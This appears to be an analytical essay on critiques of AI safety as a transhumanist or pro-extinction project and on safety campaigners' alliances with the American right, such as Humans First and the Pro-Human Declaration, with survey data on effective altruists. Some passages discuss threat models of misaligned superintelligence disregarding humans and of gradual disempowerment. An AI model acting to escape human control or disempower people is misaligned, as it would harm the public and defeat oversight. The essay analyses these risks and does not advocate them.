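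In 2004 Yudkowsky made a grander proposal, to build an AI that would carry out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. This comes closer to Torres's picture, because he hoped for a transhumanist future. But if people decided on reflection that they wanted to stay biological, an AI that followed the proposal would have to respect that.

Even if we accept Torres's first two steps, the third doesn't follow. An AI could avoid destroying the posthuman future without creating it. For example, it could do small jobs and leave people free to decide in a thousand years whether to create that future.

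In the Truthdig article, Torres defined AI safety differently, as research into making a superintelligence "controllable by those who build it", which is closer to how most people in the field use the term. Under that definition, the outcome depends on who the builders are and what they ask for. That may be a good reason to keep superintelligence out of the hands of a few companies, but it doesn't suggest that alignment research has a posthuman purpose.

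Many people worry about losing control of AI without hoping for posthumans, including most of the churches and unions behind the Declaration and, earlier, Bill Joy. Torres's qualification allows for them, so the argument has to depend on what the field's founders and the heads of the AI companies want.

### What Yudkowsky, Altman and Amodei have said

The evidence is strongest for Yudkowsky. At the end of the Bankless session, a host asked him to imagine humanity still alive alongside superintelligence in a hundred years. Yudkowsky pictured "beings of light having lots of fun" in a computing fabric powered by the Sun. He wondered whether it would be ethical to have human children when people could have transhuman ones, and compared doing so to deliberately having a disabled child. He said people might be sentimental enough to clear all the humans off the Earth and keep the planet as a park.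 He said this "was always the point".

Torres quotes most of this accurately but leaves out some qualifications, including Yudkowsky's remark that he had friends who disagreed with him strongly. In Truthdig, he describes the goal of "everyone who's been in this for a long time", but in the *Transcript* he immediately adds "Maybe not literally everyone" and narrows the claim to "the whole old crew". Yudkowsky also saw a case for letting people now alive choose eternal youth and refuse any brain upgrade. Truthdig includes this remark, but a year later Torres omitted it and wrote that Yudkowsky thinks there may be ethical reasons "to get rid of us".

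That wording suggests killing or removing people who refuse to change, but Yudkowsky's comparison was about which children to have. His remark about the park involves humans leaving the Earth, but he didn't say how they would leave, and he had just described a happy future in which minds run on computers. Still, if nobody had biological children, the only biological humans left would be ageless people who had refused upgrades. The session supports Torres's account of the future Yudkowsky hopes for, but not the idea that he would force people into it.

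Two other remarks that Truthdig quotes are harder to excuse. Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he didn't mind being replaced by a better organism, and added, "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." He told the successionist Daniel Faggella that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to get superintelligences who cared about each other and had fun. He said this was not the choice we face, but someone who thought the survival of our species mattered above all would have answered differently.

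Torres also accuses Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of hiding these hopes from readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who reads only the book may well miss them. But the two are open about them in the book's online supplement, and Torres's evidence is a footnote that their own institute published in 2024.

Torres attributes to Sam Altman the view that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines. In "The Merge", the post that FLI's preamble links to, Altman wanted a merger to avoid a future in which humans serve as the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away. But he also expected conflict between any two species that both want to dominate the planet, which is close to Torres's own view.

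Torres adds that Altman signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve people's brains for later uploading. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2018 that he had joined its waiting list, which required a refundable deposit of $10,000. Signing up is decent evidence of what Altman wants for his own brain, but not much evidence of what he wants for other people's.

The case against Dario Amodei is the weakest. In the January 2026 essay that Torres quotes, Amodei wrote that there was "a chance" of gaining the ability to radically modify human biology and that uploads "might someday" help humanity. Both remarks appear in a passage on how rapid progress could go wrong. By November, Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, was telling journalists that Amodei expects superintelligence to make all this possible within three to eight years, which is much more definite than "might someday".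 Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out, so this part of the charge is an inference from what Torres expects posthumans to do.

A few days later, Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, found further support in a *New York Times* profile that describes Amodei in 2007 excitedly telling a friend at Princeton about *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil's book predicting that technology will transform human life. The profile shows that the book influenced Amodei, but that is weak evidence of what he believes now. Torres read it at about the same time and later worked as a research assistant on its sequel, but now campaigns against the future it describes.

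### Two kinds of extinction

Torres dislikes the word "successionism" because it hides the transhumanists who want posthumans to be "extensions of us" rather than separate machines. Torres expects successionists and these transhumanists to argue more and more in public, and worries that anyone who hears only about successionists will mistake their transhumanist opponents for defenders of humanity.

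Torres uses two terms to describe what these opponents have in common. *Terminal extinction* means that *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, and *final extinction* means that it also leaves no successors. A person who says that we must prevent human extinction may mean only final extinction. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) calls this a trick, along with using "humanity" to include posthumans.

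"Trick" implies an intention to deceive, and Bostrom at least published his definition openly. But most voters who hear "human extinction" will think of their own species, so an organisation that asks for their support should tell them if it means something else. Anyone can check by asking the organisation whether it would count the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* as a failure even if happy posthumans took over. FLI more or less answers this in its preamble, where it objects to replacing humanity and even to altering it.

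Some of the people Torres criticises do not want humans to disappear. *A Tale of Two Extinctions* (Truthdig, 2025) describes *extinction neutralism*, an indifference to whether our species survives once posthumans exist, and places nearly all TESCREALists somewhere between this and outright pro-extinctionism. One example is the longtermist philosopher Toby Ord, who expects that reaching our full potential would transform us into "something beyond the humanity of today". Torres acknowledges that Ord never says our species should then die out, but thinks the two positions hardly differ in practice because humans would disappear either way.

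Torres's claim is about aims, so it matters whether people intend an outcome or only foresee it. A government that builds a motorway knows that some people will die on it, but it isn't trying to kill them. Torres's peer-reviewed article *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025) describes the main forms of pro-extinctionism as holding that it would be better for humanity not to exist. Ord doesn't believe that. If humans would die out in the future he hopes for, Torres could fairly call him reckless, but that is a different accusation and it depends on a prediction.

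### Torres's meaning of "pro-human"

Torres makes the fullest case for this prediction in "A Pro-Human Manifesto", which also lists many of the people Torres regards as pro-extinctionists. For Torres, being pro-human means wanting *Homo sapiens* to survive and flourish, and opposing its replacement by anything else, including our transformed descendants. FLI calls for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence, but Torres wants a permanent ban and would rather spend the money on ecosystems, poverty and healthcare.

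Torres doubts that anyone could ever control a superintelligence, and cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of software that keeps rewriting itself to a perpetual motion machine, since every new version would have to be as safe as the last. The comparison is weaker for a system that can't rewrite itself, or one that acts to preserve its current goals and is good at it.

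The manifesto's defence of the species is hard to reconcile with Torres's academic work. In the peer-reviewed article, Torres defends an *equivalence view*, on which going extinct is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On this view, the end of our species would not be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children. By the same reasoning, it would not be bad if everyone freely decided to become posthuman. Yet in the Truthdig article on Yudkowsky and Soares, Torres says that "we should value our species as an end in itself".

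Torres can avoid the conflict by arguing that the change would not be voluntary. Most people don't want to become software or be ruled by machines, and they would suffer if others forced either on them. This objection is strong and resembles Anthony Aguirre's argument about consent, but it would not apply to a future in which those who wanted to change could do so and everyone else was safe.

### Could humans live alongside posthumans?

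Torres distinguishes the *replacement view* from the *coexistence view*, which is held by people who want posthumans to exist without replacing us. Torres thinks coexistence is wholly implausible, and asks why posthumans would keep us around "if we're useless and in the way". Torres argues that posthumans would have no use for us because they would be better at science, work and government, and that we would take up resources they could put to purposes they considered better.

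How much posthumans would give up by sparing us depends on what they value. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation could leave us our share and still capture almost all of the Sun's energy. But Bostrom estimated in 2003 that a single star's energy could run about 10²⁵ human minds as software. On that estimate, the Earth's share of sunlight could run about 4.5 quadrillion minds, more than half a million for every person now alive. A posthuman who wanted as many happy minds as possible would therefore consider it a terrible waste to let us keep our sunlight, while one with even a mild affection for humans would consider it a small sacrifice.

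Some posthumans would probably have that affection. A person who uploads her mind may still have parents, friends and children who remain biological, and she would have strong reasons to protect them. Torres's distinction between transformed humans and separate machines therefore counts against the prediction that both would lead to our extinction. But the affection might not last, since posthumans could outlive the last person they loved by thousands of years, and they might edit their own feelings.

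Yudkowsky also thinks human survival would depend on goodwill. He told Bankless that if humans were alive at all in such a future, it would be because someone had solved alignment and the superintelligences were being "quite nice to them". Elsewhere in the *Transcript*, he agreed that an AI would need to care about us only a tiny bit to spare us. But he thought a little care would be as hard to build in as a lot, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 only occasionally still needs all of Windows 11.

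If he is right, a misaligned superintelligence would have no reason to spare us, while one aligned with humanity's wishes could keep us alive using very few of its resources. Torres's question about why anyone would keep us is therefore hardest to answer for misaligned AI, which nobody in AI safety wants. For aligned AI, the question is serious mainly if the AI obeys a few people who don't care about the rest of us.

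The economist Robin Hanson puts more trust in property rights, arguing that people should worry less about whether future machines share our values and more about whether they obey the law. If machines use property law to keep the peace among themselves, they may hesitate to rob humans, because robbing them would make the machines' own property less secure. Humans could then live on rents and dividends, much as retired people live on their savings without others killing them to take the money.

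Retired people have other protections, though. They vote, they have working relatives, and workers expect to grow old themselves, whereas no posthuman would expect to become human. Powerful groups have also respected property among themselves while taking it from outsiders. The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them when settlers wanted the land. Property rights also don't help the many people who own almost nothing.

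### Why trade might not pay for food

Another reply to Torres is that humans would not be useless, because people can gain from trading with someone who is better than them at everything. Economists call this comparative advantage, and David Ricardo explained it in 1817. Whether both sides gain depends on how much of one thing each has to give up to produce another.

Suppose that a human and a posthuman can both grow food and repair machines:

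| | Meals grown in a day | Repairs done in a day | Meals given up per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Posthuman | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.2 |

The posthuman is far better at both jobs, but it gives up more meals to do a repair than the human does. Suppose they agree to trade 0.15 meals for each repair. The human does ten repairs and gets 1.5 meals instead of growing one. The posthuman hands over 1.5 meals instead of giving up two to do the repairs itself, so each ends up half a meal better off.

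But a human who needs three meals a day still starves. Bargaining harder wouldn't help, because the posthuman would do the repairs itself rather than pay more than 0.2 meals for each, so the human can never earn more than two meals a day. Ricardo's principle guarantees that both sides can gain from trade, but not that either gains enough to live on.

The principle also assumes that each side keeps what it owns. Suppose the plot the human farms could instead power machines that produce the equivalent of 100 meals a day. A human who owns the plot can rent it out and live very well as long as the law holds, but one who doesn't own it can't afford to farm there. A posthuman that could seize the plot would gain far more than the half a meal it makes from trading.

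Something like this happened to horses. The economic historian Gregory Clark notes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. He points out that employers would have kept all of them at work at some wage, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Horses owned nothing and couldn't vote, so people would share their fate only if they lost their property and political power as well as their jobs.

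### How people could lose their protections

In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and five other researchers explain how this could happen without any AI attacking anyone. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to give people what they want.

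Taxes are one example. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes provided more than four-fifths of the US government's revenue, so a government that impoverished its workers would lose much of its revenue. A government that got most of its money from AI companies could neglect its citizens and still fund itself, as some governments with large oil revenues do. People's losses in one area could also make it harder for them to resist losses in another. Companies that had grown rich from AI could lobby for weaker laws, while AI-written media persuaded voters to accept them. Each AI might do exactly what its owner asked, so alignment in Christiano's sense would not prevent any of this.

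The paper supports Torres's belief that people are safer while others need them, but it is also evidence against Torres's account of what AI safety is for. People who work on AI safety wrote it, and it describes the permanent disempowerment of humans as an existential catastrophe that governments and researchers should try to prevent.

While people can still vote, they could protect themselves through laws, for example one that gives everyone an equal share of AI companies' profits. If that share were worth two meals a day in the trading example, the human could add the 1.5 meals earned from repairs and have enough to eat. But the human could not enforce the law alone, and whoever held power later might repeal it.

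## The objection to alliances with the political right

American campaigners for AI safety laws needed Republican votes in 2025 and 2026 because Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress. Many campaigners sought allies among nationalists and religious conservatives, and some critics on the left think the harms of these alliances outweigh the benefits. The critics make three separate charges: that campaigners make their allies more respectable, that they adopt their allies' hostility to altering the body, and that they back laws that right-wing governments will enforce against people those governments dislike.

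### The alliance against cloning

Conservatives and parts of the left had joined forces against a technology before. In July 2001 the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 to make human cloning a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, but the Senate never passed the bill. The bill covered embryos that scientists cloned for medical research and never meant to implant. Most of its supporters were Republicans who opposed destroying embryos. Dozens of progressives gathered by the activist Jeremy Rifkin also backed a ban, partly because they feared that companies would buy women's eggs and sell parents designer children. Rifkin called the new alignment "fusion biopolitics".

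James Hughes, the sociologist who later defended transhumanists against Gebru and Torres, analysed this alliance in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He added a biotechnology scale to the usual economic and cultural scales for political views, with transhumanists at one end and people he called "bioLuddites" at the other. A socialist and a Catholic bishop could disagree about taxes and marriage but both want to ban cloning. Hughes warned progressives against this alliance because religious conservatives used similar arguments about embryos and human nature to oppose abortion. He also called the belief that only humans can have rights "human-racism", so he would probably object to the Declaration's clause on AI personhood.

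The cloning bill shows that such an alliance can produce a law against a biomedical technique that both sides had set out to ban. Today's allies agree about restricting AI companies, so critics need separate evidence that the alliance also opposes altering the body.

### Who signed the Declaration

The Declaration's conservative endorsers include the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. Hardin lists them beside the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Meredith Whittaker, who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal.

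Unions and progressive groups outnumber conservative ones among the 42 organisations that the Future of Life Institute shows on the Declaration's website. They include Public Citizen, Common Cause and UltraViolet, a feminist group that campaigns for abortion rights. UltraViolet is unlikely to have signed a text it considered an attack on bodily autonomy. But the number of groups on each side is a poor measure of their influence, and in 2026 a conservative broadcaster could get a hearing from Republicans that UltraViolet could not.

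The conservative signers did not simply support the government, however. Michael Toscano accused both Silicon Valley and the federal government under Donald Trump of pursuing a "transhumanist project". Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that White House figures dismissed FLI's work as "AI doomerism" that would help China. The Declaration therefore lent legitimacy to one faction of the right in its dispute with another.

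The charge fits FLI's work in Florida better. Five days after releasing the Declaration, FLI announced that Governor Ron DeSantis had directed state agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. Neither project restricts what people do with their bodies, but in 2023 DeSantis signed bans on gender-transition treatment for minors and on most abortions after six weeks. A partnership with FLI helps him present himself as a protector of families, and critics may reasonably see that as a drawback.

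### Transhumanism as an enemy

In September 2025, conservatives met in Washington for the fifth National Conservatism Conference, or NatCon. The Argument's *A tale of two ballrooms*, a hostile account, describes NatCon as a leading event for people who want to return to "Old World ethnocentric nationalism". According to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025), speakers at earlier conferences had discussed technology mainly in relation to censorship, economic concentration and culture. This time several attacked AI companies directly, and WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* reports that many of them denounced transhumanism.

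Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri gave one of the main speeches at NatCon5. "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist," he said (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley Warns 'AI Threatens the Working Man' at NatCon5*, 2025). By transhumanism he meant partly a wish to escape the human condition and partly the concentration of power in a small elite. His practical complaints were about lost jobs and chatbots that hold sexual conversations with children or encourage suicide. He wanted strict technical standards to protect minors, and said lawmakers should think seriously about age verification for chatbots. The following month he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would require age checks and keep minors from using AI companions.

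A trade unionist could support most of this. But Hawley also said that human frailties teach humility and that human limits "make us good". That is an argument against enhancement as well as AI companies, since a treatment for ageing would remove one of those limits.

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor who has long discussed AI risk with effective altruists, went to NatCon to win over conservatives. He told them that superintelligence would ruin work, marriage and religion, and compared AI systems to immigrants who take jobs, don't assimilate and outbreed the native population. The Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025), an extract from a report in The Verge, describes how he later confronted an executive of the software company Palantir. Miller called the AI industry "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists".

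Miller accepts some enhancement, including embryo screening and gradual genetic improvement, but objects to replacing humanity with machines. His listeners could easily have missed this distinction. He also used fear of immigrants to explain the danger of AI, which may strengthen that fear even in people who never do anything about AI. For critics on the left, his speech is better evidence for the objection to right-wing alliances than anything in the Declaration.

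Transgender people have a particular reason to worry about attacks on transhumanism. Martine Rothblatt, a transgender entrepreneur, argued in *From Transgender to Transhuman* (2011) that freedom to change one's sex leads naturally to freedom to change one's form in other ways. Some conservatives accept the connection and oppose both. Anders Sandberg's argument for morphological freedom would protect access to hormones as well as brain implants, so a politician who rejects it to stop implants may have no principle left for defending access to hormones.

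Max More has spent decades answering hostile accounts of transhumanism. On 3 September 2025, in the week of NatCon, he disputed what he considered misrepresentations by the journalist Matt Taibbi and the psychiatrist Aaron Kheriaty in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. Kheriaty had warned in *The New Abnormal* (2022) that governments were combining public health, digital surveillance and police power into a "biomedical security state".

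More's fullest answers to such critics are in his essay "The Philosophy of Transhumanism" (2013). He denied that transhumanists hate the body, saying they consider it a marvellous but flawed piece of engineering that people should be free to improve. He also replied that they expect continual improvement with no final state, rather than a perfect society. His principles include self-direction and an open society, which are hard to reconcile with a medical police state.

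These answers work well against the claim that transhumanists want to force implants on the public, but less well against Hawley's complaint, which is largely about power. A libertarian who defends everyone's right to buy enhancements has not explained how to stop a few companies from controlling the technology or from making most workers unnecessary.

### Humans First

The group Humans First is a better test of the charge than a list of signatures, because campaigners built it as an alliance from the start. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* covers most of the group's history up to August 2026.

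Joe Allen covered transhumanism for Bannon's programme *War Room*. He thinks Christians should oppose transhumanism because it places human invention above God's creation. He never believed AI would bring collective ruin, but thought warnings of it were compelling enough to start a social movement. In 2025 he met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), and they began to plan one. Zhang and a colleague incorporated the movement's organisation in California in January 2026, and CAIS gave it a loan.

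Humans First presented itself to the public in March as a nonpartisan group, with a left wing led by Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, and a right wing led by Amy Kremer. Kremer had been prominent in the Tea Party, promoted the false claim that Barack Obama was born abroad, and helped to organise the Washington rally on 6 January 2021 that preceded the attack on the Capitol, though she took no part in the attack. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended her because she is good at getting ordinary people to act.

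The arrangement lasted about a month. In April, Humans First became a purely conservative organisation with Kremer as chair. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she said that left and right "operate in completely different ways". Transformer attributes the change more to pressure from AI enthusiasts close to Trump, who had attacked the group as a left-wing project. Allen left because he wanted the movement to stay nonpartisan, and McCoy left too. By August the conservative group had taken on six advisers and staff, including Cathy Latham, who had signed a document falsely certifying that Trump won Georgia in 2020. The left wing was still trying to form a separate organisation.

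CAIS had lent money to a movement meant for both sides, but within six months only the conservative half was very active. This supports the charge that such alliances can strengthen the right, whatever the founders intended.

In May, Kremer's group sent Trump a letter from more than 60 of his allies, asking him to test and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) names Bannon and Steinhauser among the signers, and The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026) counts more than 30 pastors. The signers complained of "unelected elites" experimenting on the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*.

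In the summer the group turned to data centres, which many communities oppose because of their noise and use of power and water. It promoted a national day of protest on 18 July, and *US data center protests go national as backlash grows* (Volcovici and Baertlein, 2026) reported that demonstrations were planned in at least 125 places. A "Data Center Revolt" bus tour followed in September. As *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers* (Talcott, 2026) pointed out, Kremer sits on the Republican National Committee, so a party official was creating difficulties for Republican candidates in close races. KSL's *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City* reports that at a stop in Utah, her colleague Kylie Kremer posed with a cardboard cutout of the investor Kevin O'Leary, who is leading the effort to build a data centre there.

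In October the group published its "America First AI Policy", which proposed export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). The visa restrictions added immigration to the programme of an organisation that began at a nonpartisan safety centre.

The protests were less partisan than the organisers. Before one in Kenilworth, New Jersey, some progressives wrote to a local organiser, Renee Spaziani, because they feared that Humans First also stood for white nationalism and attacks on women's rights. Spaziani did not know about Kremer's part in the January 6 rally until a journalist told her on the day of the protest. Transformer's reporter found Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties among more than 30 protesters. They wanted to stop a data centre, and most knew little about Humans First beyond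 its name. One protest can't show whether such events win anyone over to the right, but these protesters seem to have used Humans First for their own ends at least as much as the group used them.

### The charge that the movement is a front

Some people on the right make the opposite accusation. Jordan Schachtel argues in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* that effective altruists built Humans First to sell a progressive programme to conservatives. ("Astroturf" is a fake grassroots campaign.) He points out that the group's founders worked at CAIS, which has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He thinks effective altruists want to control what AI systems may say and call this safety because conservatives would reject censorship.

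Schachtel is right about where Humans First came from. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that her group had taken no money from Moskovitz and that he had not funded CAIS for several years. But she also told Transformer that Humans First had not yet repaid its loan from CAIS, and she wouldn't disclose the amount. Humans First ought to publish it, since the group itself complains about money in politics.

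Other safety campaigners are openly spending money to win over conservatives. In July, the advocacy group Public First Action announced a $15 million project for this purpose (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic had given the group $20 million in February, so a conservative who sees the group's advertisements may reasonably wonder how Anthropic benefits from them.

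Schachtel's claim about control is much weaker. Effective altruists would be unlikely to have Humans First campaign for visa restrictions if they still ran it, since AI companies and safety organisations both rely heavily on researchers from abroad. Kremer said she hadn't heard of effective altruism until a few months before Transformer interviewed her. Local residents also opposed data centres before her group took up the issue. Neither main account is disinterested, since Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action, which is on the other side of the fight over AI rules, and Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

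The accusations from left and right conflict less than they seem to, because CAIS and Kremer could both have got what they wanted. CAIS may have wanted Kremer's followers, and Kremer, who has kept the organisation, may have wanted a popular cause and some initial funding.

### Who enforces the laws

The independent newsletter Spitfire News makes the left's case about enforcement in a report on a Humans First meeting held in a Manhattan church in March 2026, before the split. Nearly everyone in the audience raised a hand when asked whether they were worried about mass surveillance. Yet the organisers supported Florida's AI Bill of Rights, which would require a parent's permission for a child to have an account with a companion chatbot.

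To apply such a rule, a company must find out which users are children, and the surest way is to check everybody. Adults may then have to upload a government ID to a private firm before they can talk to a chatbot. Hackers have already stolen such data from tens of thousands of people. A leak could especially harm a transgender person who talks to a chatbot about things their family or employer doesn't know. When Spitfire News asked Allen about the backlash against age checks, he dismissed it.

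The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) raises a related problem because it would require online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from certain harms, which gives officials some say over what counts as harmful. In 2023 its Republican co-sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, spoke of protecting children "from the transgender in this culture" shortly before she mentioned the bill. Her staff said that these were separate subjects and that KOSA would not target any community. Its sponsors later removed state attorneys general's power to enforce the duty of care, leaving enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission. Several gay and transgender organisations then dropped their opposition, but civil liberties groups such as the ACLU did not. A president hostile to transgender people can still influence the commission.

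Spitfire News concedes that policy needs some bipartisanship, but argues that Democrats help pass these bills and then get little say in how Republicans carry them out. It cites as a warning SESTA-FOSTA, a law Congress passed in 2018 by large bipartisan majorities to fight online sex trafficking. Websites responded by closing forums that sex workers had used to screen for dangerous clients, and by early 2021 federal prosecutors had brought only one case under the law's new criminal provision.

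Campaigners reply that people can work together on one issue without agreeing about anything else. McCoy told the Manhattan audience that he had made "weird bedfellows" in the fight against large AI companies. On this view, progressives who refuse to work with conservatives make it easier for AI companies to defeat regulation, without making conservatives any less powerful. Steinhauser goes further in *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI* (Townhall, 2025), arguing that conservatives are "uniquely positioned to lead the charge".

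This is a good reply when the law leaves officials little discretion. A hostile governor could do almost nothing to transgender people or migrants with a rule that every powerful AI system must have an off-switch, but he could do a good deal with a rule against content that harms children, because someone has to decide what is harmful. Progressives can therefore judge a joint bill by asking what their worst opponent could do with it, and they can sometimes fix the problem in drafting, as with KOSA.

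Humans First's request to Trump does badly on this test. If the president can approve or reject AI models before release, he can also reject one whose politics he dislikes. In July 2025 Trump had already ordered federal agencies not to buy what he called "woke" AI. Schachtel worries about progressives using the same power. A law could meet both objections by giving the decision to an independent body and limiting its tests to specified dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

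### Whether the AI industry is the reactionary side

Writing for the Reactionary Politics Research Network in October 2026, Diana Wallens turns the charge of reactionary politics against the AI industry. Wallens builds on Gebru and Torres's account of TESCREAL and argues that its adherents present the white supremacist and patriarchal outlook of earlier eugenicists as objective truth. Wallens also asks why, if extinction is really imminent, the companies whose executives warn of it don't shut down their systems.

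The companies usually answer that their rivals would carry on without them, which may be sincere but is also very convenient. FLI, however, has no systems to shut down, so Wallens's question gives no reason to doubt its warnings. The article is also unreliable about some of the ideas it attacks. For example, it describes Extropians as people who think cloning is the best way to improve humanity, although More's principles don't favour any one technology.

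The evidence of reactionary politics is stronger for people in the industry who *reject* warnings about AI. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), Marc Andreessen listed existential risk and tech ethics among the ideas he called enemies. His "patron saints" included Nick Land, a philosopher who wants to replace democracy with something like corporate rule, and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who co-wrote the manifesto of Italian fascism in 1919. Investors with similar views on regulation, such as David Sacks, later joined the Trump administration. Palantir sells surveillance technology to the immigration agency ICE.

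The administration has also sided with the industry against conservative legislators. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, proposed a bill on the most advanced AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Fiefia then defeated a sitting Republican state senator and won a seat in that chamber.

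Staying out of the coalition also has political consequences, even though Kremer and Bannon are still reactionary. Progressives who refuse to work with anyone on the right may thus give up influence to a different part of the right, which has more money and better access to the president.

### What the coalition has lobbied for

The Pro-Human AI Coalition describes its policy work in general terms, as coordination between state, federal and international efforts. Its members and their allies have been more specific:

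| Measure | What it would do | Some of its backers | Limits on enhancement or bodily autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of state AI laws, 2025–26 | Stop the federal government from overriding state rules | FLI, Bannon, unions | None |
| Florida AI Bill of Rights, 2026 | Require a parent's permission for a child's companion chatbot | DeSantis, Humans First | None, but it would probably require age checks |
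| Kids Online Safety Act | Make platforms protect minors from certain harms | Blackburn, the youth group Design It For Us | None directly, but it could limit information about gender and sexuality |
| Letter to Trump, May 2026 | Have the government test and approve powerful models | Humans First, Bannon, Steinhauser | None |
| America First AI Policy, October 2026 | Add export controls and visa restrictions | Humans First | None, but it would restrict migration |

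None of these measures would ban a drug, an implant, a genetic treatment or a gender transition. The alliance had its biggest success with the first of them, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year block on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Florida bill passed the state senate, but the speaker of the house refused to bring it to a vote. At the Manhattan meeting an organiser also praised Blackburn's plan for a national AI law, which suggests that Humans First's left wing was already promoting a conservative senator's work before the split.

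On this record, safety campaigners have not turned their allies' hostility to altering the body into law. Conservatives have greatly restricted bodily autonomy in the same years, but without AI campaigners' help. More than twenty states have banned gender-transition treatment for minors. Since 2015, Congress has attached a clause to its spending bills that stops regulators from considering trials in which doctors would implant genetically edited embryos. Many Democrats have voted for those bills, so opposition to enhancement doesn't depend on an alliance over AI.

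The alliance may hurt safety campaigners more in foreign policy. FLI wants international agreements on superintelligence, which would have to include China. Team Human's petition *Keep Humans in Control of AI* calls for a global slowdown "through international agreements", and CAIS has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers. Humans in Control, a cross-partisan group that began in January 2026, also wants a treaty that governments can verify. Export controls could help by slowing Chinese developers, and a government might offer to lift them in return for a treaty. But a movement that asks voters to support AI rules in the name of America First may struggle to persuade them to accept foreign inspectors in American data centres.

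## What surveys and experiments show

Many of the charges in this dispute are about what large groups of people believe, and reading Bostrom or the Declaration can't settle them. Researchers have surveyed effective altruists, alignment researchers and American voters, but have seldom asked the most useful questions.

### What AI safety supporters believe

Gebru and Torres associate AI safety with longtermism and the hope of a posthuman future. The largest surveys on these subjects cover effective altruists, who supply much of the field's staff and money. Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, analysed answers that about 3,000 of them gave the research organisation Rethink Priorities in late 2022. The survey included eight statements about ideas and attitudes, five of which bear on Gebru and Torres's account:

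| Statement, paraphrased | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on the very long-term future matter most when doing good | 46% | 37% |
| Most of the future's expected value lies in digital minds or other non-biological beings | 27% | 43% |
| I'm comfortable backing long shots with very large benefits | 66% | 19% |
| I accept being roughly risk-neutral, even if I'm then more likely to achieve nothing | 37% | 41% |
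| Ants are more than 10% likely to have experiences such as pain | 56% | 17% |

Effective altruists are split between supporters and opponents of longtermism, with fewer people in between. *EA Survey 2024* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) found this split among about 1,850 respondents. Average agreement with longtermism had fallen by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and agreement with a statement about digital minds had risen by about as much.

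That statement comes closest to the future Torres describes, but it doesn't mention replacing anyone. If a digital future could contain a trillion minds for every human, even a small chance of it would account for most of the expected value. Someone could accept this arithmetic and still want humans to survive. Someone could also reject the statement but hope for posthumans with enhanced biological bodies, which it leaves out.

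At most 27% of the 2022 respondents could have agreed with both longtermism and the statement about digital minds. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 12% would have agreed with both. The real figure is probably between these two, because people who held one opinion were more likely to hold the other.

Ozy Brennan argued in Asterisk that philosophy hardly matters to people who work on AI safety, because they expect a disaster within decades. The surveys give some reason to doubt this. In 2022, agreement with the first four statements in the table explained about 30% of the variation in how strongly respondents preferred longtermist causes to near-term ones. When a reader of the 2024 results raised Brennan's point, the survey team replied that people who rated AI safety highly wanted to spend almost twice as large a share of resources on longtermist work. But the survey labelled that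 category "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so someone who feared dying in an AI disaster next year would have chosen it too. People may also have joined the movement because they feared AI and adopted the philosophy afterwards.

In 2022, 47% of respondents who were highly engaged in the movement gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, compared with 26% of less engaged respondents. Gebru and Torres mostly write about influential people, whose views the average respondent may not represent.

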